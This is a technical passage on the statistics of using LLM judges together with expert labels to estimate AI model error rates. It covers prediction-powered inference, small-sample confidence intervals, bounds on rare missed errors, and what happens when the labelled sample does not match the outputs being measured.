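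Another experiment used MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot answers and GPT-4 acted as judge. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, far more often than models in such comparisons win (50% on average). But at a 50% win rate, a judge that is right 85% of the time, whether the model won or lost, has a ρ² of 0.49, which limits the factor to 1.96. To exceed two, the judge would have to be right more than 85.4% of the time.

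Savings of a factor of two are hard to reach with individual votes because people often disagree about which answer is better. If two people agree on 80% of comparisons, a judge that predicts a person's vote as well as another person does can save at most a factor of about 1.56. This limit comes from noise in human preferences, so a more capable judge may not raise it.

Newer judges have not done better on such votes. In the three Claude Opus 4 pairings that Chen and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2's error rates and the true win rates imply limiting factors of about 1.02, 1.28 and 1.02. These figures are rough because each pair of error rates comes from fewer than 50 votes. They also don't test the theorem, because the win rates are near 50%.

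Savings with a 2026 judge can exceed a factor of two when the task suits the judge. In the legal study by Drozdov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about the same sensitivity and specificity as the judge in the worked example. The attorneys marked 32.3% of the items as failures, which gives a limiting factor of about 2.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the judge agreed with the attorneys on about 87% of items, which is higher than the score of 67.7%.

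### When checking is easier than doing

The most direct way past the bound is a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues prove a general version for a model that is right at least half the time. If the judge's disagreement rate is at least a fraction ε of the model's error rate, then:

limiting factor ≤ 2/ε

In the worked example, ε is 0.14/0.20 = 0.7 and the bound is 2.9, well above the actual saving of 1.75. A tenfold saving would require an ε of at most 0.2. If only 1% of outputs are errors, even a fivefold saving would require a judge that disagrees with the experts on at most 0.4% of outputs.

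A judge might manage this where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A developer may also want to evaluate a cheap, weaker model with a strong judge. But checking isn't always easy. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared judges with scores computed by a program, on tasks that require a model to call a series of software tools. For one of the evaluated models, GPT-5's agreement with those scores fell from 87.3% on easy tasks to 73.3% on hard ones. Showing GPT-5 the correct solution raised agreement on hard tasks only to 76.9%.

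Specialised judges are another option if there is plenty of training data, but training a model to judge does not guarantee that it judges well. In the same comparison, Prometheus-2, which was trained for judging, reached only 60.2% on the hard tasks without the solution. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that one small specialised judge was 54% less inconsistent than a general model of similar size, but another was only 3% less so. Even consistent verdicts can correlate poorly with the experts' verdicts.

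Combining many judges helps less than their number suggests. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that shared mistakes can leave a large panel with few effective votes. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.5, then by the usual formula for correlated measurements, 32 judges would be worth 32/(1 + 31 × 0.5), or about two independent ones. The theorem also applies to the panel's combined yes/no verdict, and to crowdworkers whose labels stand in for experts' labels.

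### Graded scores and extra information

A graded score can carry more information than a 0/1 verdict. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound to graded scores by recalibrating them and replacing ordinary agreement with soft agreement, which is the average probability that the recalibrated score gives to the experts' label. If soft agreement is no higher than the model's score, ρ² is again at most one half.

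But grading can raise soft agreement above the model's score. The invented five-point judge from the section on missing data has a soft agreement of about 86%, while the model's score is 80%. With separate predictions for each of the judge's five scores, the limiting factor is about 2.26. Converting the scores to flags reduces it to 1.92.

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues replaced 0/1 verdicts with the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to each evaluated model's answer. This always improved the savings factor. The factor was still below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

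A developer can also use information that the theorem leaves out, such as the length of each answer, or accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes the second approach by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. The bound on unbiased estimators no longer applies, but the result depends on that range being correct.

### Labelling more of the flagged outputs

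The theorem also assumes that every output has the same chance of an expert label. Dorner and colleagues expected stratified sampling to help somewhat, and tested it with the 57 MMLU subjects as strata. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the savings factor was below two in every subject. When stronger models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and one with Llama 3.1 405B. But this test measured only what the judge adds within each subject, not the gain from using its verdicts to decide which outputs to label.

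That gain can be large. Under Neyman allocation, with flagged and passed outputs as the strata, the limiting factor compared with random labels alone is:

1 / [√(sensitivity × (1 − specificity)) + √((1 − sensitivity) × specificity)]²

The formula no longer depends on the target rate. For the judge in the example, the factor is 2.30 at any target rate, and the best split of 400 labels is always 223 flagged and 177 passed. At a target rate of 10%, the theorem limits random sampling to a factor below two, and this judge gives 1.41. Choosing the labels by this split instead raises the factor above that limit.

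The gain is harder to achieve when errors are rare. At a target rate of 5%, only about 0.6% of passed outputs are errors, so the experts would find about one on average among the 177 they label. In a third of samples they would find none, and the usual interval would then be too narrow.

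## Expert labels saved in published evaluations

Several research groups have measured how many expert labels a judge saves in practice, but they report the savings in different units. The sample efficiency factor puts them on one scale:

factor = (standard error from labels alone / corrected standard error)²

share of labels saved = 1 − 1/factor

In one of the studies below, the judge's verdicts cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, a reduction of 21%. This multiplies the effective number of labels by (4.45/3.50)², or about 1.6. The developer gets the precision of about 62% more labels, or can keep the original precision with 38% fewer. All three percentages describe the same result. Interval widths convert in the same way as standard errors. A reported ρ² is already the share of labels saved when the developer has unlimited verdicts.

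### Noisy human ratings keep savings small

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, combined automatic scores with human ratings five years before PPI. They collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written news summaries and answers to questions. Their automatic scores came from metrics of the time rather than a model judge. One was ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an output shares with a reference answer. Using these scores as a control variate reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

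One cause was the weak metrics. ROUGE-L gives a correct answer a low score if its wording differs from the reference. On the question-answering task, raters accepted 1,100 of 1,455 distinct answers, but ROUGE-L scored 815 of those below 0.5.

The other cause was disagreement between raters. Chaganty and colleagues express the two causes in one formula:

factor = (1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average rating an output would get from very many raters. γ is the variance between raters of the same output, divided by the variance of those average ratings across outputs. (The formula gives the same result as 1/(1 − ρ²) with ρ measured against single ratings, because rater noise lowers that correlation.) Even with a perfect metric, the factor can't exceed (1 + γ)/γ. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so the factor could be at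 most 2.

Giving raters a better task raises the ceiling. When raters edited each summary until it read well, and the researchers counted the edits, γ fell to 0.36 and the ceiling rose to 3.8. But the cost per summary also rose, from 15 cents to about 40.

Better judges don't remove this limit. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated win rates between pairs of models from human votes, with a judge as a control variate. Using GPT-4 as the judge saved an average of 12.2% of the votes on Chatbot Arena and 11.9% on MT-Bench. These savings are similar to those from the 2018 metrics on their tasks, even though GPT-4 evaluates text far better than ROUGE-L does.

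Zhou and colleagues saved more votes with a small judge trained for the purpose. They started with Skywork-8B, a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers by how much people would like them. Without further training, it saved 8.3% of the votes on Chatbot Arena. After they trained it on Arena votes, leaving out every comparison that involved the model they wanted to evaluate, it saved 24.8%. On MT-Bench, which has about a tenth as many votes to train on, further training raised the saving only from 7.5% to 12.6%.

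These savings are predictions from ρ², so Zhou and colleagues checked them by running the whole evaluation 1,000 times at each number of votes. The error fell with the number of votes almost exactly as predicted.

### Image labels and product search

Model judgments reduced the need for expert labels more on two tasks where the right answer is less subjective. *AutoEval Done Right* estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It used each classifier's confidence in its own answer, rather than a separate judge, to predict whether that answer was right. Across 250 random splits of the data, the estimates were about as precise as those from 1.5 times as many labels alone.

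Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, evaluated product search at Amazon using Precision@4, the share of a query's first four results that are relevant. People label single products, but the metric is calculated per query, so the correction must be too. For each query, Divekar and Majumder listed all 16 possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant results, weighted each pattern's score by the probability implied by the judge, and summed the weighted scores. For Precision@4, this sum equals the average of the judge's four probabilities, so a developer can calculate it without listing the patterns.

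They tested the method on a public set of shopping queries, with 30 labelled queries and 60,000 that only the judge had graded:

| Judge | Standard error (points) | Factor | Cost of verdicts | Cost per extra labelled query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 1 | – | – |
| Jina Turbo, a small relevance model | 4.26 | 1.09 | under $5 | under $2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 1.33 | $79 | $8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 1.62 | $946 | $51 |

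The last column divides the cost by the number of extra labelled queries the verdicts were equivalent to. Sonnet's verdicts cost $946 and were equivalent to about 18 more labelled queries, which is a poor return. In the production test described below, experts labelled 100 queries in two hours. At that pace, labelling 18 more would have taken about 22 minutes.

The problem was buying 2,000 verdicts for every label. The variance formula for the best λ implies that 300 verdicts, which would have cost about $5, would have given a factor of 1.53 instead of 1.62. Divekar and Majumder also found little benefit beyond 100 verdicts per label.

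The factor of 1.62 is also uncertain. Each standard error comes from only 50 resampled sets of labels, so it could easily be off by 10%. The paper also reports a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with 30 labels and 60,000 verdicts, which is no better than using the labels alone. More verdicts should not make the estimate worse, so chance or different settings probably explain the gap. The researchers also used the same 30 labels to recalibrate the judge and to correct it, without splitting them into folds as cross-prediction would require.

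### Picking the best of three search systems

Amazon then used the method on a shopping application in India, where many customers type Hindi words in Latin script. The team wanted to know whether a language model should rewrite these queries in English. One version translated the queries and fixed typing errors, and a second also preserved Indian product terms such as "kurti". Experts labelled 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet graded 8,400 more.

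In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) reports that the corrected estimates ranked the simpler version first, the second version next and the existing system last. A live test on customers gave the same order. Daily sales rose by about 4.1% with the simpler version and 1.7% with the second version.

This is evidence that a team can run such an evaluation quickly, but it doesn't show that the judge helped. The full paper compares the two new versions in six ways, using the first one, two or four results and a strict or loose definition of relevance. The simpler version was ahead in all six comparisons based on the 100 expert labels alone, but in only three of the corrected estimates. One of those three was strict Precision@4, where it led by 0.9 points. The paper gives no standard errors for these gaps, and it used a fixed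 λ of 0.95, which may have been too high.

The expert labels prevented a mistake, since Sonnet's raw verdicts put the more elaborate version slightly ahead. The raw verdicts were wrong because their bias was not quite equal across the two systems, or because the true difference was very small. Divekar says they could not separate the systems because they overrated all of them by a similar amount, but an equal bias cancels when a developer compares two systems.

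### When human labels alone are more precise

Lee and colleagues asked whether their corrected (Rogan–Gladen) estimate is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. They measured the sensitivity and specificity of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an old and fairly weak model. For all seven, human votes alone would have been more precise, whatever Alpaca's true win rate, though the corrected estimate using Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions with its own human votes, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human votes alone.

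Much of this result comes from the choice of estimator. As an earlier section explained, maximum likelihood averages the experts' own rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and it matches PPI++ with the best λ. Let V be the variance from labels alone and R the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With unlimited verdicts:

1/[(1 − ρ²)V] = 1/V + 1/R

V/R = ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a sample efficiency factor of V/R, which exceeds 1 only if ρ² is above one half. The factor for PPI++ is 1/(1 − ρ²), which is always 1 higher than V/R. For the judge in the worked example, the factor is 0.75 for Rogan–Gladen and 1.75 for PPI++.

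The test that Lee and colleagues set is much harder than it seems, because a judge that fails it can still save up to half of the labels with PPI++. Their Arena result means that PPI++ would reduce the number of labels by a factor of less than two for all seven judges, which is consistent with the small savings others have found on such votes. Their AlpacaEval result means that GPT-4.1-mini could more than halve the number of labels, at least over some range of win rates.

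Noise in the correction can also spoil a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six models 100 times, each time using a random 10% of the human votes for the correction. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw verdicts never gave the right order, while the corrected estimates did so 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts were right 86% of the time and the corrected estimates only 46%. With 40% of the votes, the corrected estimates were right 75% of the time, against 61% for the raw verdicts. PPI++ would probably have spoiled the ranking less often when votes were few, but the researchers did not test it here.

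*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also warns that adding a judge can make an evaluation less efficient than using real data alone. Its method is meant to guarantee that this does not happen.

### Why the factors differ

The next table puts these results beside some from earlier sections. The baseline is always the same number of randomly chosen human labels without a judge.

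| Study and task | Judge | Human labels | Factor | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues, summaries and answers | ROUGE-L and similar metrics | Varied | 1.08–1.15 | 7–13% |
| *AutoEval Done Right*, image classification | Each classifier's own confidence | Varied | 1.5 | 33% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | At least 100 per pair | 1.14 | 12% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Skywork-8B after training | At least 100 per pair | 1.33 | 25% |
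| Divekar and Majumder, product search | Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 | 1.62 | 38% |
| Lee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Large-sample formula | Below 1 (PPI++: below 2) | None (PPI++: under 50%) |
| Lee and colleagues, AlpacaEval | GPT-4.1-mini | Large-sample formula | Above 1 (PPI++: above 2) | Some (PPI++: over 50%) |
| Egami and colleagues, misinformation | flan-ul2 | 100 | 1.35 | 26% |
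| Egami and colleagues, toxicity | flan-ul2 | 100 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Ji and colleagues, wine ratings | GPT-5.4 nano | 1,875 | 1.31 | 24% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, survey answers | Small language models | 100 | 0.57–0.68 | None |

The judge's correlation with the human labels explains much of the variation in how many expert labels are saved. On the same search queries, the saving factor ranged from 1.09 to 1.62 across three judges, and extra training tripled Skywork's saving on Chatbot Arena.

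The task matters at least as much as the model. Flan-ul2, an older model, saved 26% of the expert labels on misinformation but 4% on toxicity. GPT-4.1-mini passed Lee and colleagues' test on AlpacaEval but failed it on Chatbot Arena.

Some of the differences come from how the judge's predictions were used, not from the judge itself. Most of the loss in Krsteski and colleagues' study came from giving the predictions full weight, and recalibration accounted for most of the labels saved on the wine reviews.

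The choice of baseline can also make savings misleading. Studies of active inference often report the saving compared with PPI with randomly chosen labels. Multiplying that factor by the saving factor from PPI itself gives the total saving.

Few of these results involve the strongest judge models of 2026, so the table is better evidence of what limits the savings than of how many expert labels a developer would save today on a task with clear answers.

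### Costs that the factor leaves out

The factor measures only the saving in labels, but a developer has other expenses. Chaganty and colleagues treat the automatic metric as free, and Zhou and colleagues call the cost of querying the judge negligible. The best result from Zhou and colleagues also required thousands of existing human votes, and computing time to train a separate version of the judge for each model evaluated. This approach makes sense for a platform that already has the votes and will evaluate many more models, but much less sense for a single evaluation.

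Other costs don't fall with the number of labels. The developer still has to recruit the experts, write their instructions and check their work, and someone has to write and test the judge's prompt. In the earlier budget example, the cost fell from $8,000 to $4,800, a saving of 40%. If training the experts costs $4,000 either way and preparing the judge adds $1,000 to the cheaper option, the totals are $12,000 and $9,800, a saving of 18%.

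The calculations take very little work. *AutoEval Done Right* includes short examples for an existing Python package, and Zhou and colleagues have published their code. Lee and colleagues provide a few lines of Python that compute a corrected interval from the judge's raw rate, its sensitivity and specificity, and the three sample sizes. Their code uses the Rogan–Gladen estimate, not PPI++.

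## Very few labels and rare errors

Two of the guarantees described so far hold only in large samples: that a well-weighted judge never makes the estimate less precise, and that a 95% interval contains the target 95% of the time. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their stratified intervals have this limitation. But people are most tempted to use a judge when labels are scarce, and the product-search study in the last section had only 30 labelled queries.

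### The price of estimating λ

The developer has to estimate the judge's weight λ from the labelled outputs, and with few labels that estimate is noisy. A useless judge should get a weight of zero, but in a small sample its verdicts will match the labels slightly better or worse than chance, so it gets a nonzero weight.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI++ can do worse than using the labels alone when labels are scarce. They compared PPI++ to fitting a straight line by least squares, which is also unstable with few data points, and proposed two versions of PPI++ that use more robust fits.

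Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the loss exactly for unlimited verdicts. They object to the claim in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals", which is true only as the number of labels grows. If labels and verdicts follow a normal distribution, PPI++ beats the labels alone only when

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400. (Mani and colleagues note that simulation researchers had the same result for control variates in 1981.)

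For other distributions they analyse a cross-fitted version. The developer splits the labels into two halves, computes λ on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two estimates. For 0/1 labels and verdicts, with m = n/2 and c for the covariance of Y and F, their formula means that the judge helps only if

c² > E + 2(1 − 2p)²c² / [n Var(F)]

E = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2θ)c/m + Var(Y)Var(F)/(m − 1) − (m − 2)c²/[m(m − 1)]

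E is the average squared error in the estimated covariance, and the other term arises because the two halves' estimates are slightly correlated. The next table shows how many labels the cross-fitted version needs before it beats the labels alone:

| Target rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | ρ | Labels needed, normal rule | Labels needed, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 85% | 0.65 | 10 | 10 |
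| 5% | 90% | 85% | 0.42 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 0.27 | 32 | about 2,400 |

The normal rule works well for the judge in the worked example but is far too optimistic when errors are rare. Half of a small sample may then contain one error or none, and the estimated covariance depends mostly on whether it contains that one error.

With 20 labels, the judge in the worked example reduces the variance by 24%. The reduction would be 43% if the developer knew the best λ. At a target rate of 5%, the same judge increases the variance by 24%, more than the 11% increase from a judge that guesses at random.

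Mani and colleagues tested this on two datasets from the original PPI work, drawing 50,000 samples at each sample size. AlphaFold's predictions about proteins had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, but the cross-fitted version beat the labels alone only with 20 or more labels. On the galaxy images, the minimum was 12. Using all the labels both to choose λ and to compute the estimate lowered these minimums to 10 and 6.

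### Splitting the labels or fixing the weight

Using all the labels twice introduces a small bias, about −1.1 points with 20 labels and −0.06 points with 400 in the worked example. The more serious problem is that the usual variance formula treats λ as known, so the resulting interval is never wider than the one from the labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, coverage was only 87%, lower than with either the labels alone or the cross-fitted version.

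Cross-fitting removes the bias, and its intervals covered the target about as often as intervals computed from the labels alone. But it estimates each λ from half the labels, so under the normal rule the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is about 0.35 with 20 labels.

A developer can avoid both problems by choosing λ before seeing the labels, perhaps from an earlier evaluation. The estimate is then unbiased at any sample size. With plenty of verdicts, any fixed λ between zero and twice the best value gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone, and half the best value achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in variance. In the worked example with 20 labels, any λ from 0.19 to 0.95 is more precise than cross-fitting. A λ of 0.5 is close to ideal when the target rate is 20%, but slightly worse than the labels alone when the rate is 5%. A low value is therefore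 safer when the developer is unsure.

Mani and colleagues suggest choosing plausible ranges for the judge's flag rate and for the error rates among flagged and passed outputs, then calculating which method does best across those ranges. In their illustration, no method is best across all the ranges with 20 labels, but PPI++ is with 50. The developer has to supply the ranges because 20 labels provide too little information about the judge. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), large-sample planning formulas matched simulations well, except below 20 labels.

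### Intervals that miss too often

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent values is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval is usually much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Even for a simple share of errors, the usual 95% interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. With 20 labels and a true error rate of 20%, it contains the true rate in 92% of samples. At a true rate of 5%, this coverage falls to 64%, because in 36% of samples the experts find no errors and the interval is 0% to 0%. With 100 labels at the same 5% rate, coverage is still only 88%. A sample with too few errors gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is often too narrow to reach the true rate.

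Fitting a curve requires more labels than estimating λ. In simulations reported in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals covered the true value 87.1% of the time when the same 200 labels were used to fit the prediction rule and to correct it. Cross-fitting raised coverage to 94.0%. Keeping the original estimate but correcting its variance gave 94.2%, with slightly shorter intervals than cross-fitting. With 400 labels, coverage reached 93.6% without either adjustment.

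Chen and colleagues got better results with few labels. Coverage in their simulations was close to the intended 90% for PPI, PPI++ and maximum likelihood at 20, 100 and 200 labels. This was probably helped by a target rate that was never below 10% and by computing the intervals on the logit scale.

### Remedies for small counts

The logit of a rate x is ln(x/(1 − x)), which runs from minus to plus infinity. The developer computes the interval on that scale and converts its ends back to rates. If 20 labels give an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 6.7 points, the usual interval is −3% to 23%. On the logit scale, the estimate is −2.20 and the standard error is 0.067/(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.75, which gives an interval of 2.5% to 32% after conversion. The converted interval can't go below zero, and it extends further above the estimate than below it. This method doesn't work when the estimate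 is zero or less, because the logit is then undefined.

Adding pseudo-counts solves the problem of zero errors. If the experts find no errors in 20 outputs, the developer adds two imaginary errors and two imaginary good outputs, then computes the usual interval from 2 errors in 24, which gives 0% to 19%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval, described earlier, applies the same idea to sensitivity and specificity.

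With the bootstrap, the developer draws many new samples from the labelled outputs, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate on each. If the developer also recomputes λ each time, the spread of the results includes the noise from estimating λ. But if the original sample contains no missed errors, the new samples won't contain any either.

Exact methods, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoid approximations. This interval contains every error rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low would each have at least a 2.5% chance. Its coverage is at least 95% at any sample size. For no errors in 20 labels, the interval is 0% to 17%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used it to estimate, from a small relabelled sample, how many labels in existing datasets were wrong, with an adjustment for the limited size of each dataset.

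The Clopper–Pearson interval applies to one count, but a corrected estimate combines several. The developer can compute a 97.5% interval for flagged outputs and another for passed ones, then add the two lower ends and the two upper ends, weighting each by its group's share. The chance that either interval misses its true value is at most 5%. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting money laundering, divides the allowed 5% chance of a miss in this way across three strata and five runs of a model. With the 400 labels in the worked example, the combined interval is wider, at about ±5 points, compared with ±3.0 for the usual weighted interval and ±3.9 for the labels alone.

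### One error in a thousand outputs

Suppose the target rate is 0.1%, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. About 20 of 20,400 outputs are errors. The judge flags about 222 outputs, including 18 of the errors, and misses the other two.

With random labelling and the best λ, using this judge is equivalent to having only 8% more labels, because ρ² is 0.07. Even that gain requires the developer to know λ. If the developer estimates it by cross-fitting with 400 labels, the variance is 37% higher than with the labels alone. In two thirds of random samples, the experts would find no errors. The estimated covariance would then be zero, and so would λ, the estimate and the width of the usual interval.

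By the formula given earlier, optimal allocation is equivalent to having about six times as many labels. It assigns 93 of the 400 labels to flagged outputs and 307 to passed ones. But only about one passed output in 10,000 is an error, so the experts would find 0.03 errors among the 307 on average, and none in 97% of samples.

Experts typically find 8 errors among the 93 flagged outputs and none among the 307 passed ones. The estimate is then 1.09% × 8/93, or 0.094%, and the usual interval runs from 0.03% to 0.16%. The passed outputs add nothing to the interval's width because their estimated variance is zero. In the other 3% of samples, the experts find one error among the passed outputs. That error represents about 66 outputs and raises the estimate by 0.32 percentage points, to roughly four times the true rate. The method is unbiased because of these rare large overestimates.

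The narrow interval happens to contain the target here because the judge catches 90% of errors. But the labels provide little evidence for that rate, and a much worse judge could easily have produced the same results.

### Bounding the missed errors

If a share q of passed outputs are errors, the chance of finding none among m randomly chosen ones is (1 − q)^m. The largest q that still has a 5% chance of producing this result satisfies

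(1 − q)^m = 0.05

q ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

By the rule of three, a developer who finds no errors in 307 passed outputs can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of passed outputs are errors. That upper limit is nearly ten times the target rate. The results would also be compatible with a judge that caught only about 9% of errors.

This claim depends on the labelled outputs being drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* separates it from what the revealed labels establish by themselves. Eight errors and 392 good outputs show only that the error rate in the batch is between 0.04% and 98%, since each of the 20,000 unlabelled outputs could be good or an error.

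The next table compares three ways to use the 400 labels. The upper bounds hold with at least 95% confidence and make no assumption about the judge's accuracy:

| Labels | Typical result | Lower bound on error rate | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | No errors | 0% | 0.75% |
| 93 flagged, 307 passed | 8 errors, all flagged | 0.04% | 1.4% |
| All 222 flagged, 178 passed | 18 errors, all flagged | 0.09% | 1.7% |

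Labelling flagged outputs raises the lower bound because it confirms errors. In the third option, the experts check every flagged output, so the lower bound is certain. But the upper bound rises as the experts label fewer passed outputs. Plain random labelling gives the lowest upper bound, although it would rise to about 1.2% if the experts found one error. The "optimal" allocation minimises the variance over repeated samples, which is a poor guide when nearly every sample lacks the errors that cause most of that variance.

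Tightening the upper bound on the rate of missed errors takes many labels. To show that missed errors make up less than 0.1% of all outputs, the experts would have to check nearly 3,000 passed outputs and find no errors.

Otherwise, the developer needs outside evidence about the judge. If the developer could assume that the judge's sensitivity is at least 80%, the upper bound in the second row would fall from 1.4% to about 0.2%. The 307 passed outputs can't justify that assumption, but a separate set of known errors might. If the judge flagged 90 of 100 known errors, the exact interval for its sensitivity would be 82% to 95%. The developer would still have to show that these errors are as easy to catch as those the system makes.

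## When the labelled sample does not match the outputs being measured

The calculations so far assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the developer wants to measure, or that the developer knows how the sample differs from a random one. If neither is true, the developer is applying a number measured on the labelled outputs to outputs where it may be wrong. Which number this is depends on the estimator.

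### What each correction carries over

The difference estimator applies the judge's average error in the labelled sample, −10 points in the worked example, to the new outputs. The Rogan–Gladen estimator does the same with the judge's sensitivity (90%) and specificity (85%). Conditional calibration takes the shares of errors among flagged outputs (60%) and passed outputs (2.9%) from the labelled sample and applies them to the new flag rate. With 0/1 verdicts, conditional calibration is the two-class calculation from double sampling, and PPI++ with the best λ gives practically the same answer.

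In a random sample, all these numbers are right on average, and every method gives 20%. Suppose instead that the developer uses the 400 old labels to correct the judge's verdicts on a new batch of 20,000 outputs.

In one scenario, errors become twice as common, and the judge recognises them as well as before:

judge's rate = 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 45%

difference estimator = 45% − 10 points = 35%

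conditional calibration = 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 2.9% = 29%

Rogan–Gladen = (0.45 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 40%

Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate is right. Because errors are more common, 80% of the judge's flags are now correct instead of 60%, and its bias has shrunk from 10 points to 5.

In another scenario, the mix of outputs changes. Perhaps more users ask about a topic on which the judge flags many answers, so it now flags 50% of outputs. A flagged output is still an error 60% of the time and a passed one 2.9% of the time:

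true rate = 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 2.9% = 31%

difference estimator = 50% − 10 points = 40%

Rogan–Gladen = (0.50 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 47%

Conditional calibration gives the correct 31% because it uses the same calculation as the first line. Rogan–Gladen is the least accurate because the judge's specificity on the new mix is only 71%.

With 0/1 verdicts, every method starts from the labelled sample's 20% and adds some multiple of the change in the judge's flag rate:

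| Method | Multiple | Errors double (truth 40%) | Mix changes (truth 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Conditional calibration | 0.57 | 29% | 31% |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 35% | 40% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 40% | 47% |

The intervals do not reveal the mismatch. When errors double, PPI++ gives an estimate of about 29% with a margin of ±3 points, but the true value is 11 points away from that estimate.

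### Which assumption suits which situation

The choice of method depends mainly on how the labelled outputs came to differ from the rest. If the developer chose them by their true label, for example by collecting 200 known errors and 200 good outputs, the sample's error rate is artificial, but the sample can still be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rogan–Gladen is then the right method. It also suits a system that makes the same kinds of errors more or less often than it did when the sample was labelled.

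Conditional calibration still works if the developer chose which outputs to label by the judge's verdict, perhaps by sending the experts mostly flagged ones, because the labels still show how often each verdict is wrong. It also works when the mix of outputs changes, provided each verdict is wrong equally often in the new mix. The difference estimator needs the judge's bias to be the same in the labelled sample and the outputs being measured. That is plausible for numerical scores from a judge that is always too harsh by the same amount, but rarely for 0/1 verdicts.

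Lee and colleagues list these assumptions in a table of five estimators, including the raw judge rate and the expert labels alone. They argue for Rogan–Gladen because developers often build a labelled set in advance to study the judge's mistakes and then leave it fixed, while new batches of outputs have different error rates. They consider it reasonable to treat the judge's sensitivity and specificity as constant because the same judge and prompt grade both the labelled set and the new outputs.

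They tested this with the same simulated judge as in the other experiments, which catches 70% of errors and passes 90% of good outputs. The error rate was always 50% among the 1,000 outputs being measured, and ranged from 25% to 75% among the 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. When 25% of the labelled outputs are errors, these settings imply average estimates of 25% from the labels alone, 34% from conditional calibration and 40% from the difference estimator. The last figure equals the raw judge rate because this judge has no bias at an error rate of 25%, so the difference estimator makes no correction on average.

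The simulation held sensitivity and specificity fixed, so it was bound to favour the method that assumes this. Lee and colleagues also state that the difference estimator and conditional calibration require the same error rate in both sets. That is true for their kind of shift, but in the changed mix above, conditional calibration was still right even though the error rate rose from 20% to 31%. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could change how the judge behaves. They suggest measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for, say, short and long responses, correcting the estimate for each group, and then combining the results.

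Comparing the judge's flag rate on the labelled sample with its rate on the other outputs can reveal a mismatch without new labels. If the 400 labelled outputs were a random sample, the judge's flag rate on them should be within about 4.5 points of its rate on the other 20,000. A gap of 15 or 20 points, as in these scenarios, means that the samples don't match. The check can't show which assumption still holds, and a small gap doesn't prove that any of them does.

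Labelling a new random sample avoids the choice. In the scenario where errors double, 100 new labels and the best λ would give an interval of about ±6.5 points. Rogan–Gladen with the 400 old labels would give ±4.8, but that interval is valid only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

### Convenience samples

Developers sometimes label whatever is easiest to get, such as outputs in the experts' own language. Suppose half of all outputs are in English, but 320 of the 400 labelled outputs are. The judge's average error is −4 points on English outputs and −16 on the others, so it is −10 overall. In the labelled sample it averages −6.4, so the difference estimator gives 23.6% instead of 20%.

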